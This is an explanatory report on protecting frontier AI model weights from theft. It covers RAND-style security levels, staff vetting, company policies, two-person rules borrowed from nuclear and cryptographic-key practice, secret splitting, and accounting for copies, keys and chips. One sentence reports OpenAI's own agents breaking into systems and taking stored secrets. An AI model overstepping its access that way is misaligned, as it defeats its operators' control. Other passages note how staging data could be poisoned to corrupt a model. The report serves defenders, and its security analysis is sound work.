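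- **Supply chain.** The company inspects its hardware and its suppliers, and it also screens incoming data. Training text, code or prompts from outside might contain material that corrupts a model, so they wait in a separate staging area for checks.
- **Personnel.** Five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, determine how closely the company vets and watches each employee.

The draft acknowledges that the data checks are a weak point. A company that isolates its network will still want to bring in outside data, and nobody has a reliable way to detect hostile content from a sophisticated attacker. The draft can therefore require only the best available screening and more research.

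### Vetting the people

Every position gets a sensitivity level (SenL), and every employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. SenL-1 covers ordinary office access and requires new checks every 18 months. Staff at SenL-3 must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, the company interviews candidates and their references, and employees must give notice of travel. SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. The company checks them every 13 months, monitors their work intensively and restricts what they do after they leave. Two people must authorise critical operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a custodian.

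Every terminal on the SL5 network must be inside a secured area, and only SenL-5 staff may enter such an area without an escort. If the rules are applied literally, a company with several hundred researchers would need custodians to accompany most of them all day, or it would have to promote many of them to SenL-5. Promoting them would conflict with keeping the group of custodians small. A later version of the rules will probably have to separate permission to use a terminal from custody of the weights.

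Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, but doubt that it is enough. A company can use only sources legally open to it, which presumably exclude intelligence files on people whom a foreign service has approached. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit the monitoring, and it is unclear how to vet foreign staff to the same standard. Thiergart and colleagues suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information-sharing agreements or new legislation. That would help, but government vetting can also fail, as it did with Edward Snowden, who held a clearance.

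The draft leaves other large questions open, including whether even doubly encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attack by a state. The limits on moving weights between enclaves may rule out training one model across several sites, and suitable chips may not exist in time. For now the company's own security chief would certify its buildings, and it is an open question how much such a certificate would be worth. The draft also leaves defences designed for misaligned models to later versions.

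Current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the default path automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 is reached, according to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The protection would then come too late for the companies it is meant for, so timing may matter most. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

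In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposes a larger effort, a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would give the government and companies the option of SL5 if it became strategically important. The Task Force also speaks of keeping that option open. This approach lets a company prepare now and accept the loss of productivity only if it has to. But a state can steal the weights before anyone decides to switch SL5 on, or in the six months after that decision.

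### What the companies promise

By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, describes the policies as commitments to test models for these risks and respond with measures that include information security. The companies write the policies themselves and can rewrite them, as Anthropic's record shows.

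Anthropic has its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which includes an ASL-3 with a similar name to RAND's SL3. The security plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), which date from October 2024 and which Anthropic called non-binding, also resemble SL3 in content. Staff would get temporary access to the weights after several people approved it, researchers would use tools that don't expose the weights file, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

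ASL-3 and SL3 differ, however, in the attackers they are meant to stop. Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND puts insider threats in OC3 and designed SL3 largely to reduce them. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3, even if it has bought much of the same equipment.

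Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. GovAI reports that Anthropic now thinks some of its commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

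The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July mentions RAND's SL4 only in its recommendations. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. For the weapons risk, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects and a central log of all critical development work, which it will search for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

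Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development. For weights, this is partly right, because guarding one model at SL4 achieves little if a thief can take an equally good one from a competitor at SL2. The argument fails when one company is clearly ahead, because its weights are then the ones worth stealing. Anthropic retains a stronger promise for that case. If it has, or will imminently have, a model capable of automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

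Even the industry-wide recommendation of SL4 may be a level too low. Anthropic says that at the stage of automated research, not even users backed by top-tier states should gain much ability to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights. SL4 is meant to stop most of those states' standard operations, but a model that can automate AI research is an obvious target for a top-priority operation, which is why Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 at the same stage. Anthropic leaves room for a higher level by saying that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime.

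The public can see little of the progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that by 2 April the company had chosen and started two of its ambitious projects. Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid describing its current defences to attackers. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell from the roadmap which of RAND's levels the company has reached.

### What outsiders can tell

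Independent judgements of the companies' security are mostly unfavourable and rather general. *After Mythos*, a paper from the Washington policy institute IAPS, concludes that most frontier companies' current security leaves them vulnerable to highly capable state and criminal actors. If capable criminals could get in, most of these companies are below SL3, since SL3 includes protection against crime syndicates. RAND was somewhat more favourable about the lower levels in 2024, when many of its experts understood that organisations already had many of the listed measures in place. Neither judgement is an audit of a named company. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's own agents is more specific evidence, because systems from which the agents could take stored secrets would probably not resist a professional thief well.

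The best-known lapse at Anthropic involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a limited number of companies could test it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day and were still using it regularly when the article was published two weeks later. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

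SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor. The source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) describes the forum as a private chat on Discord. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to The Next Web, it also said there was no evidence of any effect on its core systems or of access beyond the contractor's environment.

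These reports contain no indication that the group obtained the weights, so Anthropic could stop its members by closing the account. The April failure was in the chain of control. For two weeks, people Anthropic had not approved could run one of its most restricted models.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a commentary on AI policy, took the episode as a sign that Anthropic's security was inadequate for safeguarding dangerous capabilities. That seems fair for access to the model, but the incident is weaker evidence of how well Anthropic guards the weights file, which may have much stronger defences than a contractor's login. Contractors are also a route to weights, however, and RAND's SL3 already calls for a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came through trusted outsiders who had been given the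 file.

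## Does a two-person rule work for weights?

Whoever leaked LLaMA or the Mistral model apparently didn't need anyone else's agreement. The usual remedy is a two-person rule, which can require a second person both for sensitive acts and for being in a sensitive place. Armed forces have long applied this rule to nuclear weapons and secret keys, and both RAND and Thiergart and colleagues want it for weights. It is harder to apply to weights because most sensitive acts on them are commands to a computer, and a second person can approve a command without understanding it.

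### Two people around a warhead

The rule is strictest for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step in the task, so a clerk who simply watches a technician would not qualify. Commanders must also keep the number of people involved to the minimum the operation needs.

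Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), each unit marks out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. A unit must report a violation as soon as a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not anyone did. Team members may briefly lose sight of a colleague if the colleague could not have reached anything that matters; the instruction's example is a visit to the lavatory. Team members who see a wrong act must stop it immediately and report it.

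The Air Force also restricts who may pair with whom. The person who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with somebody inside it, nor can two people who have only interim certification form one. An unqualified visitor needs a full two-person team as escort. The people who store and account for tamper-evident seals may not install them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a team that could reach a weapon. Sigma 14 is a category of secrets about how someone might set off a weapon without permission, so the rule keeps experts on defeating the safeguards off the teams that enforce them.

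In missile silos, the hardware helps enforce the two-person rule. Launching takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

The two-person rule assumes that the two people are unlikely to be corrupt together, so it is paired with screening. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), officials can look at a person's medical, police, employment and credit records, and they keep evaluating people after certifying them. Everyone in the programme must report behaviour, including their own, that might affect reliability. An official can also suspend people from nuclear duties without starting to revoke their certification, for instance while they are taking medication or under short-term stress. That probably makes people more willing to admit to a problem.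 The SL5 draft copies some of this screening in its sensitivity levels, but with fewer records to draw on.

### Keys, copies and the Walker ring

Cryptographic keys are a closer precedent for weights than warheads are, since a spy can copy a key and leave the original in the safe. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling the Navy's keys to the Soviet Union around the start of 1968. The Navy's cipher machines took their keys from printed cards. When a key expired, the person in charge of it had 72 hours to destroy the card, and Walker copied the cards before they were destroyed. The Soviets could use the keys because North Korea had captured a working cipher machine aboard the American ship *Pueblo* in January 1968.

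Walker recruited Jerry Whitworth, a Navy man in the same line of work, who kept supplying keys after Walker retired in 1976 and lost his own access. Walker also recruited his brother and his son. The ring lasted until May 1985 and ended because Walker's former wife had contacted the FBI, not because of the Navy's own controls. An inventory of the cards at any point in that time would have shown nothing missing.

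The first reforms concerned the number of people with access. In June 1985 The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage* reported that the Navy would let fewer of its people see classified material and start random briefcase checks. In November the Pentagon's Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), recommended that employees should generally not work alone where Top Secret material was in use or stored. The commission found that the department formally monitored trustworthiness and stability only among people with access to nuclear weapons. It wanted a special programme for those who handled large quantities of cryptographic material or its most sensitive uses. By 1988 officials had decided to emphasise two-person control of keys and were speeding up the move to electronic keys.

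In communications security (COMSEC), the two-person rule is called two-person integrity. The US Air Force applies it to every Top Secret key and to the equipment that generates such keys. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a training text, two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the material. The container has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

The two locks are simple and effective, but someone from each group of combination holders has to be available whenever a ship needs a key. A Navy veteran commenting on the blog Schneier on Security (2005) remembered the post-Walker rules as "a scheduling nightmare", with everyone at every level divided into two groups. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with the two-lock design.

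Two-person integrity would have made Walker's work much harder, since he needed time alone with the cards. It might not have stopped the ring altogether, because Walker recruited a friend in the same job and could perhaps have recruited the colleague with the other combination.

### From the safe to the computer

The computer version of the rule is dual authorisation, which NIST lists as control AC-3(2). The one-sentence control requires an organisation to enforce dual authorisation for certain privileged commands or other actions, which the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues include the control in their draft for SL5 and also leave that choice open, though they emphasise operations on the protected models and the keys that encrypt them.

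A two-person rule works only if it covers the right acts. These include copying weights out of an enclave and decrypting a backup, as well as less obvious acts such as raising an output cap or approving new software that will touch the weights. Changes to the approval system itself matter most, because an administrator who can create accounts alone could create a fake second approver and then approve anything. The Air Force doesn't let the person at the door serve on a two-person team, which suggests that whoever runs the approval system for weights should not count as one of the two approvers.

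The draft requires a custodian's approval for operations on weights. It also requires two authorised people to be in a protected room at all times, so even a custodian may not be there alone. The second requirement covers actions that a command log would not record, such as opening a server or photographing a screen.

A two-person rule is also expensive. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time staff before allowing for holidays and illness. Three rooms would take at least 26 people. A company could reduce the cost by locking the rooms at night, if the rule allows them to be empty. Escorting visitors adds to the cost. The draft asks for one custodian to accompany a visitor, but the Air Force would require two qualified people, because a visitor who can't recognise a wrong act can't serve as a check on the escort.

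The second person has a harder time understanding what the first is doing on a computer. A trained technician can see a colleague reach for the wrong part of a warhead, but an approver at a company sees a request, perhaps with a thousand lines of code attached, one of which might send data somewhere it shouldn't go. To make review easier, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming inside the weight enclaves. Staff would have to test and sign all code before it runs there, so reviewers could examine a fixed text instead of following someone typing commands.

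Even so, a reviewer can be right about every request and still miss a theft. Thiergart and colleagues warn that current chips have no mechanism to stop someone from combining individually authorised operations to remove data. Suppose one job reads a slice of the weights for a legitimate test, another writes test results to a shared folder, and a third copies that folder to the office network. Three pairs of reviewers could each approve one job in good faith, so a person or program also has to review the whole sequence.

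The rule also has to apply wherever the weights go. No two-person rule at Mistral could have stopped the customer's employee who leaked its model. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggest that outside auditors should examine weights in a secure room, without phones or storage devices, instead of receiving a copy. The developer would then keep its rule in force during the audit, though this would be less convenient for the auditors.

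### Splitting the key

Where software enforces dual authorisation, one person may be able to act alone if the program has a flaw or a dishonest administrator changes it. The SL5 draft therefore allows companies to enforce the rule with "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms" as well as with approval workflows. With these mechanisms, the company encrypts the weights and divides the key so that no single custodian has the whole key.

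The crudest way to split the decryption key is to give each of two people half its digits. Each then knows half the key, and if either loses their half, nobody can decrypt the weights. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a better method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the line's direction open.

Take a tiny secret, the number 7, and do all the arithmetic modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The company picks a random multiplier between 0 and 10, say 3, and uses the line

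f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

The secret is the value at x = 0. Three custodians, Ana, Ben and Carla, get the values at 1, 2 and 3:

- Ana gets f(1) = 10.
- Ben gets f(2) = 13, which leaves 2.
- Carla gets f(3) = 16, which leaves 5.

If Ana and Ben combine their shares, the value goes from 10 to 2 in one step. The change is −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the multiplier is 3. One step back from Ana's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. Ben and Carla find the same multiplier from 5 − 2 = 3, and two steps back from Ben's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7 modulo 11. Ana and Carla are two steps apart, and their values differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The multiplier is again 3 per step, and one step back from Ana's point gives 10 − 3 = 7.

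Ana learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. Her share would also be 10 if the secret were 4 and the multiplier 6, or if the secret were 0 and the multiplier 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits her share with exactly one multiplier, and the company chose the multiplier at random, so all eleven remain equally likely. A real key has far more digits and needs a much larger prime than 11, but the method is the same. To require three people instead of two, the company adds a term in x² with another random multiplier, because it takes three points to determine the resulting curve.

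This scheme is called 2-of-3, and it survives the loss of one share. If Carla leaves or forgets her password, Ana and Ben can still open the file and issue new shares. (They should then encrypt the weights under a new key, or Carla's old share will still work with a share that somebody stole from Ana or Ben.)

Splitting the key has a serious limit, because the machine that combines the shares then holds the whole key. An administrator or hacker with access to that machine could save a copy and never need the custodians again. The machine that created the shares has the same weakness. Companies can create and combine the shares inside tamper-resistant hardware, or use threshold cryptography, in which each custodian's device performs part of the decryption and the complete key never exists in one place. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so a split key protects stored copies but does little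 for those in use.

### How many custodians?

A two-person rule fails if two people conspire, or if an attacker gains control of both. The risk depends heavily on how many people could serve as one of the two. Suppose each custodian has a 1% chance of being compromised, whether by bribery, blackmail or a hacked account, and that these chances are independent. With n custodians, the chance that at least two are compromised is

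1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

The first subtraction removes the case where nobody is compromised, and the second removes the case where exactly one person is.

| Custodians | At least one compromised | At least two compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 26% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

Requiring two people cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 with ten custodians, but by a factor of only about 2.4 with 100. Adding a third approver does not make up for the larger group. The chance that at least three of 100 people are compromised is still about 8%, many times the chance that at least two of ten are.

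The 1% figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies could give a reliable one. If better vetting brought it down to 0.1%, a group of 100 would have about a 0.5% chance of containing two compromised people, roughly the same as ten people at 1%. Thorough screening can therefore substitute for a small group. But a private company's vetting is limited, as Thiergart and colleagues admit, while the company can cut the number of custodians without anyone's permission.

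RAND's experts disagree over whether to limit access to the low tens of people. On security alone, these figures support the stricter limit. The staffing figures explain the objection, since keeping two people in each of three rooms at all times would already use up a group that size. Both sides could get much of what they want if permission to be in a room were separate from power over the weights. Perhaps ten people could approve a copy or hold a share of the key, while a larger staff watched the rooms without being able to do either.

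The National Security Agency adopted both remedies after Edward Snowden's disclosures. In 2013 its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators and said the agency would cut their number by about 90%, mainly by automating their work.

The table is based on the worst case, in which two compromised custodians can arrange to approve the same request. If a computer assigns reviewers at random, the chance that both members of any given pair are compromised is only 1 in 10,000, however large the group. If two of 100 custodians are conspirators and one submits a request, the chance that the other is assigned to review it is 1 in 99. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one match is about 40%. That is uncomfortably high if the requests look innocent, but much less worrying if each has a fair chance of alarming an honest reviewer.

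The most doubtful assumption is that custodians are compromised independently of one another. Walker's accomplices were his friend and his relatives, so one compromised person led to the next. A flaw in the company's login system could also give an attacker access to every custodian's account at once. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the risk for a group of ten rises from 0.4% to 1.4%, and cutting the group further would hardly help. Giving the two approvers separate login systems, on devices from different makers, would be better.

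### When the second person stops looking

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, questioned whether more checks bring more security. Backups can fail together, as they would with the shared login. People may be less careful when they know somebody else is checking. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, as a company would if it gave another 50 people access because two people must now approve everything.

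A common problem with approvals is that reviewers become less careful over time. A reviewer who gets 200 requests a day and spends a minute on each needs more than three hours to get through them. After months in which every request has been harmless, approving without reading seems reasonable. The people making requests may be careless too, assuming the reviewer will catch any mistakes. AI agents could greatly increase the number of requests, making the problem worse.

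Sagan argues that redundancy can backfire, but he doesn't show that it usually does. A thief can't be sure that the second person will be inattentive, and even a careless approval leaves a record with two names. But a company that relaxes its other controls because it trusts these approvals could end up less secure than if it relied on one person who knows that nobody else will check.

Companies can test their reviewers by planting fake malicious requests and counting how many get through. A thief with one attempt has a 10% chance of getting a request approved if reviewers catch nine in ten, and an 80% chance if they catch two in ten. In the second case, the company should stop counting the second approval as a serious barrier.

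The nuclear rule suggests the main remedy is to require reviewers who understand the task well enough to recognise a wrong step. For weights, that would mean an engineer who knows why someone wants a copy, what the attached code does and where the output will go. Such people are scarce and have other work, so the company would have to have them review only rare acts, such as moving a copy or changing the permitted software, and let automatic rules handle the thousands of routine jobs. This would also make a small group of custodians more practical, because they would have less to do.

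Conspiracies are a harder problem than inattention. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard University, and Sagan collected insider cases in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). In 1998, a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. Both were Sikhs, and the Indian army's storming of the Sikhs' holiest temple had given both of them a motive.

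The Northern Bank in Belfast had a two-person rule for its vault. In 2004 robbers took relatives of two employees hostage, and the employees then helped them steal about £26 million. Background checks could hardly have predicted this, since the pressure came from outside and applied to both men at once. To guard against similar coercion, a company holding model weights could keep the custodians' names confidential and choose each pair at short notice. It could also delay any export of weights by a day or so, because legitimate exports are seldom urgent and hostage-takers would have to avoid discovery for longer.

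NIST advises organisations to consider rotating two-person duties to reduce collusion. Rotation separates long-time colleagues and limits how long a corrupt pair can count on each other. It requires enough people to rotate, but ten custodians make 45 different pairs, so a company need not expand the group for this. Rotation doesn't help when a reviewer doesn't understand the request, and it may make that problem worse by moving people away from the systems they know.

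### Emergencies

NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring dual authorisation when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. If an intruder is copying weights, an engineer working alone should be able to cut the connection without waiting for a colleague's approval. But a thief can exploit an emergency exception by creating an emergency.

The nuclear manuals limit the exception. The US Air Force lets people depart from the two-person rule when an immediate threat endangers people's safety or a weapon's security, but war exercises don't count as such a threat. The Department of Defense lets crews deviate from its general safety rules in an emergency, but they may never use a weapon or hand it to allied forces without a valid order.

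A rule for weights could follow the same pattern. One person could block outgoing traffic, suspend an account or stop a job, but would have to explain the action to a second person soon afterwards. Copying weights out, decrypting a backup or adding a custodian would take two people, even in an emergency. Deleting the last copy should also take two, since nobody can undo it.

A two-person rule is difficult to apply to stopping a model. An unnecessary shutdown of a company's internal research model loses a few hours of work, so one person can be allowed to order it. If soldiers are relying on the model, a single frightened or malicious administrator could put them in danger by switching it off. Requiring a second approver would protect them from that, but it would also slow the response when the model itself has gone wrong. The operator has to decide which of these failures would be worse before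 deploying such a model. If it requires two approvers, it also needs a second authorised person on duty at all times.

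## Can copies of weights be accounted for like nuclear material?

Two custodians can approve every copy of a model's weights and still not know, a year later, how many copies exist or where they are. Nuclear plants handle a similar problem with plutonium by recording what comes in and goes out, measuring what is left, and investigating if the figures don't match. This check doesn't work for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A company can still keep useful accounts of other things, such as encryption keys, disk drives and outgoing data.

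### How a plant accounts for its plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear plants to check that governments are not secretly using their material for weapons. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) explains how the accounts work. The operator divides the plant into material balance areas, such as a storeroom or a line of tanks. It must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, everything inside. From time to time it takes a physical inventory, which means measuring all the material on hand, and then it closes the account for the period:

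material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Suppose a store starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 120 kg and ships 90 kg. It should then hold 530 kg, so if the inventory shows 527 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. Inspectors check the operator's records and measure some of the material themselves.

If an area holds only countable objects, such as finished fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. Plants that process liquids and powders rarely get zero, because measurements are imprecise and powder sticks to the equipment.

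Seals reduce remeasuring by showing whether someone has opened a container, though they don't keep anyone out. The simplest have unique markings, while electronic ones monitor a loop of cable and log every opening. In *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) point out that pipes, valves and pumps make full coverage by seals and cameras impossible in many parts of a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

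The IAEA also has to decide how large a loss matters. It uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary added timeliness goals, under which inspectors aimed to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The agency now adapts its inspections more to each country.

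American plants must also guard against their own staff. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985), as amended, the strictest rules start at 2 kg of plutonium, though they exempt reprocessing plants. Accounting staff must be independent of production, and the plant must take an inventory at least every six months. Its checks must be able to detect records falsified by any one employee, or by an accountant colluding with a colleague who has a role in both the accounts and physical security. A plant must report a theft within an hour of discovering it. Inventory differences are exempt from that deadline, presumably because most are measurement errors.

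### How 263 kilograms could go missing

Measurement errors add up to a lot of plutonium at a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg a year and closes its accounts once a year. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% at such plants, which gives a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nobody has taken anything, the accounts will be off by more than 80 kg about one year in three.

The plant therefore needs an alarm threshold. To keep false alarms down to 5%, it has to set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be 95% sure of an alarm, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

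1.645 × 80 + 1.645 × 80 = 3.29 × 80 ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. If a thief took just one, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, hardly more often than with no theft. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the same formula to estimate a similar figure, 246 kg, for a real plant, Rokkasho in Japan (cited in Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

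A lower threshold would catch smaller thefts but cause more false alarms, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators may respond by ignoring the alarms or switching them off. More frequent inventories would help more. The plant handles about 154 kg a week, so the same formula gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg for a weekly inventory. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate some of the material while the plant is running. Even accurate weekly accounts would probably miss a thief who took 154 grams a week, or 8 kg in a year.

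Large losses of nuclear material can go unnoticed for months. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a pipe leaked for about eight months before safeguards staff noticed a discrepancy in the accounts in March 2005. Lyman reports that the spilled liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or almost 24 significant quantities. Several safety instruments were not working properly, so the discrepancy was the first sign of the leak. Staff took another month to confirm it. Four years earlier, the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational.

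Clearing up a discrepancy can be slow too. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kg unaccounted for, much of it apparently powder stuck in the equipment. The operator spent $100 million on removing and cleaning the old equipment and installing new, and did not bring the figure below 10 kg until November 1996.

### Why a stolen copy leaves no gap

A computer can count files exactly, so a company guarding weights doesn't have the plutonium plant's measurement problem. Suppose it starts the month with 160 registered copies of a model, makes 12 more and deletes 9. It then counts 163 copies:

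160 + 12 − 9 − 163 = 0

If an employee also uploaded a copy to a private server during the month, the company would still count 163 copies and get zero. The equation works for plutonium because stealing a kilogram leaves the plant a kilogram short, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

Someone who steals weights also has less to conceal than someone who diverts nuclear material. The IAEA lists ways to hide a diversion, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection and replacing fuel with dummies. Each takes work and could expose the culprit. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the thief has no shortage to hide, though they may still have to deal with logs of what they did.

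Counting copies still has some use. A shortage could mean that a drive has disappeared or that somebody deleted a copy without recording it. A surplus means that the company's systems hold an unregistered copy. Usually an engineer has forgotten about it, but a thief could have prepared it for removal. For weights, a surplus may be a better warning than a shortage, which is the main worry at a plutonium plant.

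The nuclear thresholds don't transfer well either. One complete copy of the weights is already a significant quantity, since a thief can make as many more as they like. There is also almost no conversion time. Turning plutonium metal into bomb parts takes an estimated 7 to 10 days, but a thief with suitable hardware could probably have a stolen model running within hours. A thief can transfer even a file the size of Kimi K3's over a fast connection in minutes. Monthly or even daily counts would come too late to stop this, so a company needs to record each event as it happens.

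Seals transfer better to model weights than inventories do because they detect access, and a thief needs access even to make a copy. Suppose an employee takes a backup drive from a safe, copies it overnight and puts it back. The next morning, the inventory will be correct and the file will be unchanged, but an electronic seal on the safe would have recorded the opening.

### Numbered copies and named custodians

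COMSEC, the system that protects cryptographic keys, already accounts for items that people can copy. An American organisation that holds secret keys has a numbered COMSEC account with a named manager. Each item has a title and an edition, and the most sensitive items also have serial numbers. When a manager passes an item to another account, the recipient signs for it, and a central office tracks who holds what. Managers regularly check their holdings against that office's records, and two people sign the report when they destroy a key.

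These accounts quickly reveal a lost package or a missing receipt, and they give investigators a short list of people to question. But they don't reveal copies that nobody registered, such as the ones John Walker made. COMSEC limits the damage by replacing keys often, so a stolen key soon becomes useless for new messages. A company can't do this with weights, because a stolen model will work as well as before even if the company trains a new one.

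A company could also mark each copy by slightly changing a few thousand of its weights, too little to affect the model's answers, and recording which custodian received which changes. If a copy then appeared online, as LLaMA did, the company could tell whose it was. This would probably deter careless customers more than spies. A foreign intelligence service would not publish its copy, and a thief could obscure the marks by retraining the model or by comparing two differently marked copies.

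### Keys and drives

If a company encrypts every stored copy of the weights, it can concentrate on accounting for the keys, which are smaller and fewer than the copies. Tamper-resistant hardware can hold the keys and record each time it releases one to decrypt a copy. A thief who takes only an encrypted file cannot use it without later obtaining the key.

The company has to match each key release to a job, not just watch the total. In the earlier example, 156 groups of chips serve a model. If each group restarts twice a week, the hardware releases keys 312 times a week. Nobody would notice a 313th release in the weekly total, but it would stand out as the only one without a registered job. This check reveals unauthorised decryption, but it misses a thief who copies the weights from memory after an authorised job has decrypted them, or who obtained a key before it went into the hardware.

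Storage media are physical objects, so the nuclear equation works for them. Opening stock plus purchases, minus drives destroyed or sent away, should equal the number on hand. The count would reveal a stolen backup or a discarded drive that never reached the shredder. It would miss a drive somebody borrowed and returned, a private drive an employee brought in, and any theft over the network.

The nuclear rules on sampling would be too weak for drives. For sealed items, the Code of Federal Regulations lets plants check a random sample if the sample has a 99% chance of detecting a loss equivalent to 2 kg of plutonium. Suppose a vault has 2,000 containers, each holding 100 grams of plutonium. A thief would have to take 20 of them to get 2 kg, so checking about 410 containers is enough. But a single drive can hold all of a model's weights. To have a 99% chance of noticing one missing drive out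 of 2,000, an AI company would have to check 1,980 of them, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

### Chips able to run the model

A thief needs chips to run stolen weights, and chips can't be copied like files. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for borrowing from nuclear rules because the means of training leading models are physical, scarce and expensive. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear-related good covered by international export guidelines has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, followed by chain-of-custody records and random audits.

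*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check where the chips are. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. Alternatively, servers around the world could send signals to the chips and time their replies. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it can't be more than 1,500 km from the server, because light can't travel further than that and back in that time. But if someone extracts the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies, another device can answer from somewhere else.

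Scher and Thiergart also discuss "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. This is close to a material balance, since a chip can't spend the same hour on two full-time jobs. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If it can't explain 1% of them, the gap is 16,800 chip-hours. At that rate, hiding a training run that needed all 10,000 chips for three months would take 25 years. But 16,800 chip-hours a week would keep 12 eight-chip servers running constantly, and each server can hold a model the size of K3.

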